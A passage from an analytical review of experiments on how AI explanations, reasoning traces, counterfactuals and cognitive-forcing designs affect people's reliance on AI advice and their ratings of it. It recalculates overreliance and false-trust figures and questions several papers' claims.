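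Explanations may also have helped some people more than others. Among people who said they couldn't solve a problem, accuracy was 46.7% with the answer alone and between 51.2% and 58.9% with an explanation. Among those who said they knew the solution immediately, accuracy was 80.0% with the answer alone and between 61.5% and 79.2% with an explanation. These subgroups are small and self-selected.

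Written reasons can contain information about accuracy that readers fail to use. Karvetski (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, analysed over 55,000 forecasts from a forecasting tournament, each with the forecaster's written reasons. Language models scored the reasons for 60 patterns of reasoning, and these scores predicted which forecasts were accurate. People's ratings of the same kind of text were less consistently related to accuracy and gave too much weight to length. The forecasters were human, but a loan officer could also give too much weight to the length of an AI's justification.

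### Two measures of misplaced acceptance

Palod and colleagues mainly measure "false trust", the share of accepted answers that are wrong. False trust was highest, at 47.3%, when participants saw the answer alone, yet Palod and colleagues conclude that adding traces or after-the-fact justifications increases it. They acknowledge this result in a footnote and suggest that the participants who saw only the answer knew too little to tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

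The overreliance rate, by contrast, is the share of wrong answers that people accept, and it follows from two other figures in the paper. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall is the share of right answers that people accept. Because half of the AI's answers were right,

overreliance = recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision.

With the answer alone, the rate is 0.609 × 0.467 ÷ 0.533, or about 53%. Palod and colleagues also report this rate directly, as "misjudgment", and their figures are within about one percentage point of the calculated ones.

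| What people saw | Precision | Recall | Overreliance, calculated | Overreliance, reported | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 53.3% | 60.9% | 53% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| One-sided justification | 56.2% | 75.0% | 58% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 55.4% | 64.6% | 52% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Reasoning trace | 57.9% | 76.0% | 55% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Arguments on both sides | 59.1% | 67.7% | 47% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

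By false trust, the answer alone was the worst version. By overreliance, the one-sided justification was. The rankings differ because false trust also depends on how many right answers people accept. Suppose people judge 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones at the reported rates:

- With the answer alone, they accept about 60 right answers and 54 wrong ones. Of the 114 answers they accept, 47% are wrong.
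- With a one-sided justification, they accept about 74 right answers and 58 wrong ones. Of the 132 they accept, 44% are wrong.

The justification led people to accept four more wrong answers, but it also led them to accept 14 more right ones, so a smaller share of the answers they accepted were wrong.

Which measure is more useful depends on the question. A bank that wants to know what share of the AI's mistakes its officers let through needs the overreliance rate. An auditor who sees only the loans that officers approved on the AI's advice would want to know what share were mistakes, which corresponds to false trust. But false trust also depends heavily on how often the AI is right. If R1 had been right nine times in ten and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, false trust would have been about 9% with the answer alone and 8% with a one-sided justification,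 even though people would have been no better at spotting errors.

People accepted 58.0% of wrong answers when they saw the one-sided justification, compared with 46.9% when they saw arguments on both sides, and they rated the one-sided justification more helpful. The evidence for concern about explanations in general is weaker, since neither measure shows that they made people worse at spotting errors than seeing the answer alone. People accepted wrong answers about as often with a trace (54.0%) as with the answer alone (54.2%), and slightly less often with a summary.

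Palod and colleagues' figures also don't support their claim that arguments on both sides were the only version that genuinely improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw arguments on both sides accepted right answers about 21 percentage points more often than wrong ones, and so did people who saw the trace. The gap was 16 points with a one-sided justification, 15 with a summary and 6 with the answer alone.

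People were equally accurate with the trace and with arguments on both sides, but with the trace they accepted more of the AI's answers, both right and wrong. These effects cancelled out because the AI was right exactly half the time. If the AI were right nine times in ten, the same acceptance rates would give an accuracy of about 72% with the trace and 66% with arguments on both sides.

Arguments on both sides may also have made people more sceptical without pointing to real errors. In an example reproduced in the paper, R1 had solved a calculus problem correctly, and the reasons for doubt were possible mistakes that it had not made, such as forgetting a factor of a half.

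All of these differences are uncertain. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the 95% confidence interval around each overreliance rate extends about ten percentage points either way. Accuracy with arguments on both sides was 60.4% (interval 53.4% to 67.1%), and this interval overlaps the one for the answer alone (46.1% to 60.1%). Palod and colleagues made 12 comparisons between arguments on both sides and the other versions, covering accuracy and how often people accepted right and wrong answers. Only two differences were statistically significant. With arguments on both sides, people were more accurate than with the answer alone (*p* = 0.032) and accepted fewer wrong answers than with a one-sided justification (*p* = 0.017). One or two such results could arise by chance among 12 comparisons. The differences in helpfulness ratings are much clearer, so this experiment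 provides better evidence about which versions people rate as helpful than about which ones improve their decisions.

### Confidence before and after an explanation

Palod and colleagues compared different groups of people, but one experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* followed the same people through each decision. Twenty-seven master's students solved visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel of a pattern. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation. At each stage they could change their answer, and they rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The explanation was either a paragraph by the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap of the parts of the image that most affected the prediction.

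| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Average confidence (out of 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer made students much more accurate but no more confident, while seeing the explanation made them more confident (*p* = 0.010) but no more accurate (*p* = 0.960). Confidence ratings alone would therefore have wrongly suggested that the explanation helped more than the AI's answer.

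The explanations did not help students notice the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong, students were right 33.7% of the time both before and after the explanation. When the AI was right, their accuracy fell from 64.8% to 62.0%.

With only 27 students, the experiment could have missed a modest effect on accuracy. It also had no group that looked at the puzzle a third time without an explanation, so part of the small rise in confidence could have come from extra time to think.

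Confidence may also affect whether people follow advice. When students' initial answers differed from the AI's, those who gave the lowest confidence rating switched to the AI's answer 81.8% of the time, compared with 35.9% for those who gave the highest. An explanation that makes people more confident in an answer without making the answer more accurate may make them less willing to change it later, although the experiment did not test this.

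### Well-written explanations of energy forecasts

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) used a placebic explanation to test whether text raises confidence regardless of its content. Language models made all the decisions in their experiments, so the results are only indirect evidence about people.

A forecasting model predicted a French household's weekly electricity use from its use in earlier weeks, the time of year and public holidays. Lukassen and colleagues computed SHAP values for 60 forecasts and had two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, turn the values into short written explanations. In an earlier study by the same group, *From XAI to Stories* (2026), language models had rated the quality of such explanations at 4.0 to 4.8 out of 5. One scoring guide in that study instructed the language model to act as a user with no technical background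 and rate whether an explanation contained enough information to judge how close the forecast was to the true value.

Lukassen and colleagues then tested directly whether the explanations helped with such judgements. In one task, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 classified a forecast's error as small, medium, large or very large. They always received the forecast and its inputs. Some conditions added the SHAP values, figures on the forecasting model's overall accuracy, or both, and one condition added both along with the written explanation. Other tasks involved predicting how the forecast would change if its inputs changed, learning from five earlier weeks, and recognising unreliable forecasts. Each row of the table compares two conditions that differed only in whether the models received written explanations.

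| Task | Accuracy without the text | Accuracy with the text |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the size of the error | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| Estimate the size of the error (repeated with a placebo) | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict the effect of changed inputs | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after studying five earlier weeks | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise reliable forecasts | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Recognise unreliable forecasts | 30.0% | 15.0% |

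None of the differences in the first four rows was statistically significant, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate benefit. Estimating the error was hard for the models with or without the text. Always answering "medium" would have been right 48.3% of the time (29 of 60 errors), which is better than any result for this task in the table.

Lukassen and colleagues used an explanation written for a different week as a placebo. Average confidence was 3.81 out of 5 without any text, 3.90 with the placebo and 3.95 with the real explanation. They conclude that the mere presence of text raised confidence. The evidence for this is thin, because the increase was significant for the real explanation (*p* = 0.002) but not quite for the placebo (*p* = 0.051), and in the first error-estimation task the real explanation produced no significant increase.

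Their clearest result concerns unreliable forecasts. The researchers made the forecasts misleading by altering the household's past electricity use so that it was implausibly low in cold weeks and implausibly high in warm ones. The language models that wrote the explanations described these numbers as if they were normal. Overreliance and false trust both got worse with the explanations. The models judging the forecasts accepted 85% of the unreliable ones, up from 70% without explanations, and 98.3% of the reliable ones, up from 95.0%. If half the forecasts were unreliable, the share of accepted forecasts that were unreliable would rise from about 42% to 46%.

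Lukassen and colleagues suggest that the gap between quality and usefulness may be larger for people than for language models, because people are typically more easily swayed by fluent writing. They may be right, but Hong and Roth found that language models gained much more than people from explanations of a model's answers, and people may also know things about a household that the models overlooked. Settling the question would take an experiment with people.

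### Wrong scores for job applicants

Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, tested how people respond to explanations of wrong advice. They asked 218 people to rate how well six job applicants fitted a position, from 0% to 100%. Participants saw each applicant's CV and a suitability score from an AI system. The score was accurate for three applicants and 40 points too low for the other three. The researchers had set the correct scores by asking six graduate students in organisational psychology to rate the applicants.

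Half of the participants also saw a bar chart of how five features, such as final grade and English skills, had affected the score. For the wrong scores, the researchers shifted the bars downwards so that anyone who compared the chart with the CV would notice a problem. In one chart, the applicant's final grade counted heavily against them even though the CV showed it was above average.

People who saw the charts rated their own understanding higher than people who saw no charts did (3.04 against 2.58 out of 5). The two groups gave almost the same ratings for trust and for the system's competence. The charts made little difference to people's decisions when the scores were accurate, but when the scores were wrong, people who saw the charts made decisions closer to those scores.

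The charts were supposed to make the system's errors easier to see, but people who saw them corrected those errors less, even though they felt that they understood the system better. Hunsicker and colleagues had expected the opposite, and they found this in an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be repeated. People could still notice errors when they had the charts. Across both groups, participants moved an average of 27 points away from wrong scores and 15 points away from accurate ones.

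The charts did not change how much officers said they trusted the system, but they did increase how well officers said they understood it. A bank that asked only about understanding would have concluded that the charts helped.

### Law school admission questions

Explanations can also improve both ratings and accuracy. In another experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, 80 students answered ten logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. ChatGPT-5 supplied an answer to each question, and the researchers chose the questions so that six of its answers were right and four were wrong. One group of 20 saw only ChatGPT-5's answers. Each of the other groups also saw either its written explanations, explanations by a human expert, or the probability it gave to each option.

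| What students saw | Accuracy | Accepted correct AI answers | Corrected wrong AI answers | Rated understanding | Rated trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% | not compared | not compared |
| AI-written explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% | 4.40 | 4.45 |
| Expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% | 3.85 | 3.80 |
| Probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% | 3.26 | 4.00 |

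Students who saw the AI-written explanation were by far the most accurate, and only they did better than the AI's own accuracy of 60%. They also gave the highest ratings of understanding, clarity and trust, although the differences in trust were not statistically significant. The three kinds of additional help came in the same order for rated understanding as for accuracy. The order for trust was different, because students trusted the probabilities more than the expert's explanation but were less accurate with them.

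Students with AI-written explanations were more accurate than the answer-only group mostly because they followed the AI more often when it was right, which added about 16 percentage points. Correcting more of the AI's errors added another 8 points. The answer-only group had plenty of room to improve because it rejected more than a third of the AI's correct answers.

The paper suggests that explanations helped on the LSAT because the questions and the explanations are both verbal, whereas a reader has to translate a paragraph about a visual puzzle back into shapes. An LSAT question also contains the information needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of an explanation against the question. This may be why the result differs from the loan officer's situation in Chen and colleagues' argument, where an explanation computed from the model adds no evidence about whether the model is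 right. Palod and colleagues' participants also read arguments about the problem itself, but the problems were too hard for most of them, so they had less chance of checking the arguments.

The comparison with the visual puzzles does not prove this account, because the experiments also used different AI models, students and explanations. In a larger experiment with the visual puzzles, 20 of the 100 students worked without AI help and the other 80 each saw one of four kinds of help. Accuracy was 24.6% without help and between 53.5% and 60.5% with it, with no significant difference among the four kinds. Students who saw AI-written explanations corrected 16.2% of the AI's errors, and students who saw probabilities corrected 37.5%, though the differences across all four groups narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.055). Yet the students who saw explanations rated their understanding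 almost as highly (4.10 against 4.21). On the LSAT, where AI-written explanations worked far better, rated understanding was only slightly higher, at 4.40. A bank that saw a rating of 4.1 or 4.4 for its own system could not tell from the number whether the explanations were working for its officers as they did on the LSAT or as they did on the puzzles.

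## Decision aids that improve accuracy but are rated worse

On the law school questions, students rated the explanations that helped them most the highest. The opposite can happen when an aid helps people by making them think harder. Researchers have reported this for interfaces that delay or withhold the AI's advice, and for explanations of what would have to change for the AI to decide differently. If the pattern is real, a designer who drops the lowest-rated design may be dropping the most useful one. In most of these experiments, however, the evidence that users disliked the better aid is weaker than the papers' summaries suggest.

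### Making people think before they accept advice

Cognitive forcing comes from medicine, where checklists and pauses before a diagnosis interrupt doctors' habitual reasoning. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. They argued that people seldom examine each explanation, because doing so takes effort, and instead form a general impression of how competent the AI is. They tested three designs that were meant to change this:

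- Decide first: people make their own decision, then see the AI's suggestion and explanation and can change their answer.
- Wait: a message says for 30 seconds that the AI is processing the image, which gives people time to form their own view before the advice appears.
- Ask: the advice appears only if people click a button.

The researchers compared these with a condition without AI and two ordinary designs that showed the suggestion and explanation at once. One of these two designs also showed the AI's confidence when it was uncertain. The 199 participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one similar in flavour, choosing both from lists of about ten. The simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it missed that ingredient and suggested removing one already low in carbohydrates.

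| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the right ingredient, all plates | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Removed the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Removed the ingredient the AI wrongly suggested | not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| Also chose the best replacement, all plates | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Also chose the best replacement, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

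When people chose which ingredient to remove, cognitive forcing cut overreliance from 64% to 48%. They still did much worse than people who had no AI on the plates where the AI was wrong. For the complete decision, which included choosing a replacement, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Forcing did not improve overall accuracy, and the table suggests that this is because people did worse with it when the AI was right. On those plates, they must have removed the right ingredient about 72% of the time with the ordinary designs and about 67% with forcing. The AI was right on three quarters of the plates, so this five-point loss nearly cancels the 19-point gain on the rest. At these rates, forcing would improve accuracy only with an AI that is right less than about 79% of the time. That threshold is rough, because it comes from rounded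 averages and the five-point loss may be due to chance.

Buçinca and colleagues say in their summary that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, but the direct comparison supports a weaker claim. On five-point scales, the only significant difference was that people rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 without forcing). Average ratings were slightly lower with forcing for trust (3.72 against 3.91) and for willingness to use the system frequently (3.62 against 3.78), but these differences were not significant. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another in results or ratings, so the experiment can't rank them.

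The claimed trade-off between accuracy and user ratings rests mainly on correlations. People who trusted the AI more, or who wanted to use it more, corrected fewer of its errors. This could happen even if everyone used the same design, since people who trust an AI tend to follow it. Lower trust may also be justified, because someone who has caught the AI overlooking the potatoes on a plate has good reason to trust it less.

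Better evidence comes from splitting participants by need for cognition, a measure of how much people enjoy demanding thinking. The upper half trusted the forcing designs less than the ordinary ones (3.56 against 3.89) and were less willing to use them (3.44 against 3.75), but their overreliance when choosing an ingredient fell from 77% to 57%. In the lower half, overreliance fell from 50% to 37%, which was not significant, and ratings hardly changed. The group that benefited more from forcing therefore liked it less. Showing people arguments on both sides of an answer, as Palod and colleagues did, produced a similar but milder trade-off between overreliance and rated helpfulness.

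### Explanations without a recommendation

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, tested whether people who get help from an AI also learn to decide better without it. They reasoned that people learn from an explanation only if they think about it, so they treated learning as a sign of how carefully people used the explanations. They did not collect ratings of the designs, so the study doesn't show whether people like designs that force them to think.

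Participants chose which of two meals contained more of a nutrient. Each question depended on one fact, such as that avocados are high in fat, and each fact came up three times: before any help, with help, and afterwards without help. The researchers measured learning as the share of the possible improvement that people made between the first and last questions. A score of 0.34 means that, on average, people closed about a third of the gap to a perfect score. For comparison, some facts came without AI help. After answering those questions, people were told whether they were right, and in some cases they also read an explanation.

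| Help from the AI | Improvement while helped | Learning from the AI's help | Learning from "right" or "wrong" only | Learning from an explanation after answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Own decision first, then both | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Explanation only | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

All three designs improved people's answers while they had help. Only people given an explanation without a recommendation learned significantly more than people who were just told whether they were right, and a second sample confirmed this. The explanation said, for example, that avocados are a significant source of fat, and people had to work out for themselves which meal to choose.

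Buçinca and colleagues included deciding before seeing the AI's recommendation among the forcing designs they tested, but people in Gajos and Mamykina's study learned nothing extra from it. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that deciding first may reduce overreliance by making people reflect on what they already know, without making them combine that knowledge with the AI's information. If so, a loan officer who decides first might rely less on the model without becoming a better judge of loans.

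The AI in these experiments was always right, so they can't show whether people would notice a wrong explanation given without a recommendation. Such an explanation may be just as persuasive as a correct one. The screens also differed, with arrows pointing to the explanation when there was no recommendation and to the recommended answer otherwise. People with a high need for cognition learned more from the explanation alone (0.388 against 0.255).

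The design would also be hard to copy for a credit model. A bank could show a loan officer that an applicant's two late payments both fell within the past six months and leave the decision to her. But she could tell from a SHAP chart what the model recommended, even if the bank hid the recommendation.

### Counterfactual explanations of loan decisions

Two studies from 2025 report that counterfactual explanations improved decisions although people found them harder to understand. An example of such an explanation is that the model would have approved a loan application if the applicant had asked for a smaller loan. Both studies used loan applications and mostly inexperienced participants.

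Chae, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making*, studied process monitoring, in which a model uses a company's records to predict how an ongoing case will end. Their model predicted whether applications to a Dutch lender would succeed. Each of 179 people judged four cases, two with correct predictions and two with wrong ones. They decided first with the prediction alone, then again after seeing one kind of explanation. The researchers told about half of them that the AI was 96% accurate and the rest that it was 63% accurate, although everyone saw predictions from the same model.

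| Explanation | Change in correct decisions (out of 4) | Satisfaction, told 96% accurate | Satisfaction, told 63% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | +0.31 | 3.41 | 3.19 |
| List of the most important features | +0.20 | 3.66 | 3.39 |
| If-then rule | +0.05 | 3.80 | 3.61 |

(The second and third changes are calculated from the group averages.)

Only the gain from counterfactuals was statistically significant (*p* = 0.002). People were least satisfied with counterfactuals and found them slightly harder to understand. They liked the rules best, but the rules hardly changed their decisions. Chae and colleagues did not report a significance test for the satisfaction ratings, but the explanations ranked in the same order whichever accuracy figure people had heard.

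The gain itself is doubtful because the paper's figures are inconsistent. Most of the gain came from people who saw counterfactuals after hearing that the AI was 63% accurate. After the explanations, they reportedly made 2.84 correct decisions and agreed with the AI 3.48 times, on average. At least one of these averages must be wrong, because they add up to 6.32 and the highest possible total is six. Two of the AI's four predictions were correct, and accepting a correct prediction adds one to both counts. A wrong prediction adds one to only one of the counts, whether the person accepts or rejects it.

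Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users’ decisions*, gave 288 people eight practice applications and then eight scored ones. Some people had no AI, some saw the AI's prediction, confidence and accuracy, and the others also saw one of four kinds of explanation. People found counterfactuals harder to understand than a bar chart of how much each feature contributed (*p* = 0.015).

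Cau and Spano write in their abstract that counterfactuals enhanced accuracy, but the *p*-value was 0.0149, above the threshold of 0.01 they had set because they were testing several hypotheses. They found no significant differences when they compared the groups directly. The estimated benefit of the bar chart was also almost as large as that of the counterfactuals (0.34 and 0.39 on the log-odds scale). The study is therefore weak evidence that the less understandable explanation led to better decisions than the more understandable one.

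If the gain is real, little of it seems to have come from following correct advice. In an exploratory analysis, Cau and Spano let the effect of each explanation depend on whether the AI was right. The estimate for counterfactuals was 0.87, with an adjustment of −0.84 for correct predictions. If the 0.87 applies to wrong predictions, as the reporting implies, counterfactuals multiplied the odds of a correct decision by about 2.4 when the AI was wrong and barely changed them when it was right.

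Cau and Spano conclude that counterfactuals encouraged people to follow correct predictions, based on a separate estimate that agreement with the AI rose more for correct predictions than for wrong ones. But that difference can also arise when people agree less with wrong predictions, which fits the accuracy figures better. This would help the loan officer, whose job is to catch errors. The practical gain could still be small, because the AI was wrong in three of the eight scored cases but on only about 17% of its test data. At that lower rate, a benefit limited to errors would shrink by more than half.

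### Learning more and feeling that one has learned less

Education researchers have similarly compared how much students feel they have learned with how they do on tests. Deslauriers and colleagues (2019) compared active teaching, in which students work on problems, with lectures in an undergraduate physics course. According to the summary of that study by Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues (2024) in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, students knew more after the active sessions but felt they had learned less. Deslauriers and colleagues suggest that the extra mental effort lowered students' opinion of their own learning.

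Boedeker and colleagues ran their own randomised trial with 146 medical students and found that both test scores and ratings were higher for active sessions than for lectures. Each student attended a lecture on one topic and an active session on another, and the topics were high blood pressure and reading electrocardiograms. Both formats used the same slides, cases and questions. In the active sessions, teams discussed each question for a minute or two before the instructor explained the answer. In the lectures, the instructor talked through the options. Test scores were 0.27 standard deviations higher after active sessions, and a combined rating of enjoyment, learning, the instructor and the wish for more such teaching was 0.56 standard deviations higher.

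The ratings did not show which students had benefited. Students with above-average grades scored almost the same after both formats (a difference of 0.05 standard deviations), yet they rated the active session 0.48 higher. Students with lower grades gained 0.43 standard deviations more on the test than the above-average students did, but their ratings rose only slightly more.

*Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge* (Allen and Baughman, 2016) reports a smaller experiment in which students were more knowledgeable and confident after an active workshop but not more satisfied. Only 39 students completed the questionnaire. Together, the classroom studies don't support a general rule that people dislike what teaches them more.

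People can also fail to notice when an easy aid harms their learning. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand high school students different kinds of help with maths practice. Students with a standard chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without it. They did not report having learned less. A second version that gave hints instead of answers improved practice even more and largely avoided the harm. Gajos and Mamykina's experiments also found that people learned little from help that supplied the answer.

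### Effort as a misleading sign or a real cost

The explanation that Deslauriers and colleagues propose could also apply to AI. People who struggle with a case may blame the aid, while people who read a smooth explanation and agree with it may credit it with helping them. Low ratings would then come from users misjudging why the task took effort, and designers could ignore them.

The AI experiments only partly support the idea that people rate these aids worse because they take effort. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people found the task no more difficult with forcing than with the ordinary designs (2.84 against 2.86), so reported difficulty can't account for the other ratings. The people who most enjoy demanding thinking were the ones who disliked forcing, the opposite of what effort aversion would predict. Cau and Spano report that counterfactuals made decisions feel easier when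 the AI was right. The researchers who ran the 2020 experiments on the fat content of meals suggested that people may have taken effort as a sign that the AI was competent. People may also object to delays, extra steps or loss of control, which a question about difficulty wouldn't measure.

Low ratings may also accurately reflect the effort an aid requires. An officer who handles 60 applications a day would lose half an hour to a 30-second wait on each. She can judge better than anyone else whether she would like to use such a system frequently. Buçinca and colleagues' participants were not clearly wrong to prefer the ordinary designs either. Forcing did not make their decisions more accurate overall, so it was worth the effort only if following a wrong suggestion did more harm than rejecting a right one.

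A decision aid can also lose its benefit if people dislike it enough to stop using it. Buçinca and colleagues warn that users may resist systems with forcing, which would reduce adoption. In the bank example, the less popular design B would lose its advantage over design A if more than about a third of the officers switched it off.

Buçinca and colleagues propose using forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision substantially, such as when the AI is uncertain. The rough threshold of 79% also supports this, because forcing reduced accuracy on the plates where the AI was right. A bank could show officers the AI's high-confidence recommendations immediately and ask them to decide first on the rest. This would work only if low confidence is a good predictor of the model's errors.

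Ratings might also recover once people get used to an aid, but the AI experiments were too short to show this. Buçinca and colleagues asked for ratings after 13 questions, Chae and colleagues after four cases, and Cau and Spano after 16.

The evidence from teaching is indirect and mixed. Boedeker and colleagues' students had a year's experience of team-based learning before the trial, which may partly explain why they rated the active sessions highly. The trial's light version of active teaching may also have required less effort than the one in the physics course. *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports a survey in which students judged their course as a whole. In classes with a lot of group activity, 67.5% agreed that they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little. This suggests that a dislike of active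 teaching can outlast the first few sessions, although the classes may have differed in other ways, such as how well instructors guided the work, which the paper's title suggests is relevant. A bank could test its own aid by repeating the questionnaire after several months and recording how many officers still use it.

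## Professionals using tools in their own work

Most participants in these experiments were students or members of the public, and lay people often rated their understanding of an AI system well above what tests showed. Professionals might judge better, because they know enough to check an explanation and their mistakes at work have consequences. Studies of data scientists, clinicians, hospital shift planners and software developers suggest that expertise helps in some respects but does not eliminate the gap. There is less evidence about the effect of real consequences, since only the developers were doing their actual jobs during the study.

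### Data scientists reading charts of a model

Data scientists build models for a living, so they should find XAI charts easier to use than almost anyone. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about common problems in their work, such as badly filled-in missing values. The researchers then built six of these problems into a task for 11 data scientists.

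Each participant received census data, a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year, and charts from one of two tools. One was SHAP, and the other charted a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate effect for each fact about a person. The researchers had planted several faults. In one, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, which made the predictions spike at 38.

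Participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems on average, although the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. Ten of the 11 doubted that a model trained on 1994 data would work today, and eight recognised that they could not improve the model by studying 20 misclassified cases. Participants noticed the other four problems, which were faults in the data, only 11 times out of a possible 44. Four people noticed the spike at 38. Another comment on it was "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". On average, participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

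Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw the real charts, and the rest saw charts with the labels rearranged so that the least important facts appeared to be the most important. People who saw the rearranged charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, but no less confident that they understood the charts or that the explanations were reasonable. They also rated the model as equally ready for use. About two thirds of all respondents leaned towards deploying it.

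Depending on the type of chart, only 1.9% to 5.6% of participants accurately described what the score axis represented, and about half showed no understanding of it.

The survey also contains some of the better evidence in favour of ratings. People's confidence that they understood the charts correlated at 0.49 with their scores on four multiple-choice questions, such as which fact was the third most important. People who saw GAM charts were both more accurate and more confident than people who saw SHAP charts, so people gave higher ratings to the tool that was easier to read. However, the questions tested only whether people could tell what a chart showed, so someone could answer them all correctly from a chart with rearranged labels without noticing that it made no sense.

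In exploratory analyses, people who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model.

### Clinicians and wrong recommendations

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 US clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Each clinician handled five cases alone and 12 with a recommendation that supposedly came from a machine learning model. Eight of the recommendations were right and four were wrong. Five specialists had scored 24 drugs for each patient as a poor choice (0), a fair one (0.5) or the best one (1).

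| | No recommendation | Right recommendation | Wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of the chosen drug | 0.357 | 0.384 | 0.299 |
| Confidence in the decision (out of 5) | 3.67 | 3.65 | 3.62 |
| Rated helpfulness of the recommendation (out of 5) | not applicable | 3.52 | 3.40 |

Clinicians made significantly worse choices when the recommendations were wrong, but correct recommendations did not significantly improve their choices. Their confidence barely changed in either case. They rated wrong recommendations as less helpful, but only by about a tenth of a standard deviation.

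The recommendations came with no explanation, a placebic one, a list of four relevant facts from the patient's history, or prescribing rules of thumb such as favouring sedating drugs for patients with insomnia. When the recommendation was wrong, clinicians scored lowest with the list of facts (0.262), the only version with which they did significantly worse than on their own. They also gave this version the highest average helpfulness rating, 3.48 compared with 3.36 to 3.38 for the others, so a designer who had only the ratings would have had no warning of the low score. The differences in helpfulness were not significant and the confidence intervals for the scores overlap, so the experiment doesn't establish that the list was the worst version.

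With recommendations, clinicians scored 0.356 overall, almost the same as they scored alone. They would have scored 0.667 if they had followed every recommendation. The scores measure agreement with five specialists, so a low score does not necessarily mean a harmful choice.

Clinicians who described themselves as extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those with no familiarity. Yet clinicians with more familiarity tended to rate the recommendations as more helpful (a correlation of 0.32). Some of this may reflect careless answers. The 5% rate is close to the roughly 4% expected from picking at random among the 24 drugs, and the researchers recruited participants through social media and paid each a $20 gift card.

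### Shift planners in a hospital

In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tested a prototype that suggests changes to a ward's shift plan, such as giving a nurse a day off when the ward has too many staff. The participants, all from one hospital, were twelve ward managers or their assistants, who regularly draw up such plans, and four nurses. Each person accepted or declined six suggestions with explanations and six without, in random order. The explanations were short phrases such as "reduction of overstaffing". Eye-tracking glasses recorded where people looked.

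| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted (of 6) | 4.44 | 4.50 |
| Confidence in decisions (out of 7) | 5.69 | 5.75 |
| Share of viewing time on the suggestions | 18.7% | 23.8% |
| Share of viewing time on the shift plan | 73.2% | 65.3% |

In interviews, 11 people called the explanations meaningful and useful, and several said the explanations made them trust the system more. But in questionnaires, the same people gave similar scores for trust, explainability and user experience with and without explanations, and none of the differences was significant. People may give more praise in interviews than in questionnaires. In one interview, the moderator asked whether the explanations had helped to improve trust, and the participant simply said yes.

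Only the change in viewing time was statistically significant. Rollwagen and colleagues conclude that people used the explanations as reassurance and checked the shift plan less, much as people accept placebic explanations. This is possible, but the explanations also added text next to the suggestions, and reading it would raise that area's share of viewing time even if people checked the plan just as carefully.

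The study counted how many suggestions people accepted but did not score whether they accepted the right ones. If explanations had led planners to accept one more good suggestion and one fewer bad one, the count would be the same. The result therefore shows that the explanations did not make people more compliant on average, but it does not show whether they improved decisions.

In a separate task, the same people read forecasts of staffing needs, some with a shaded band that widened when the forecast was less certain. Liao and colleagues' respondents had rated such information as the most important for decision support, but the planners and nurses struggled to use it. Many thought a peak in the band meant high uncertainty, even after reading a note explaining the width. Adding the band lowered their confidence from 5.00 to 3.94 out of 7, but did not significantly change their answers to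 questions about the forecasts themselves. Their confidence was not significantly related to how well they answered.

These planners were experienced in scheduling but not in reading uncertainty bands. The data scientists' experience did help them read charts, because their job was closer to that task. Twenty years of lending would likewise help a loan officer spot an implausible reason for a rejection, but might not help her read a SHAP chart.

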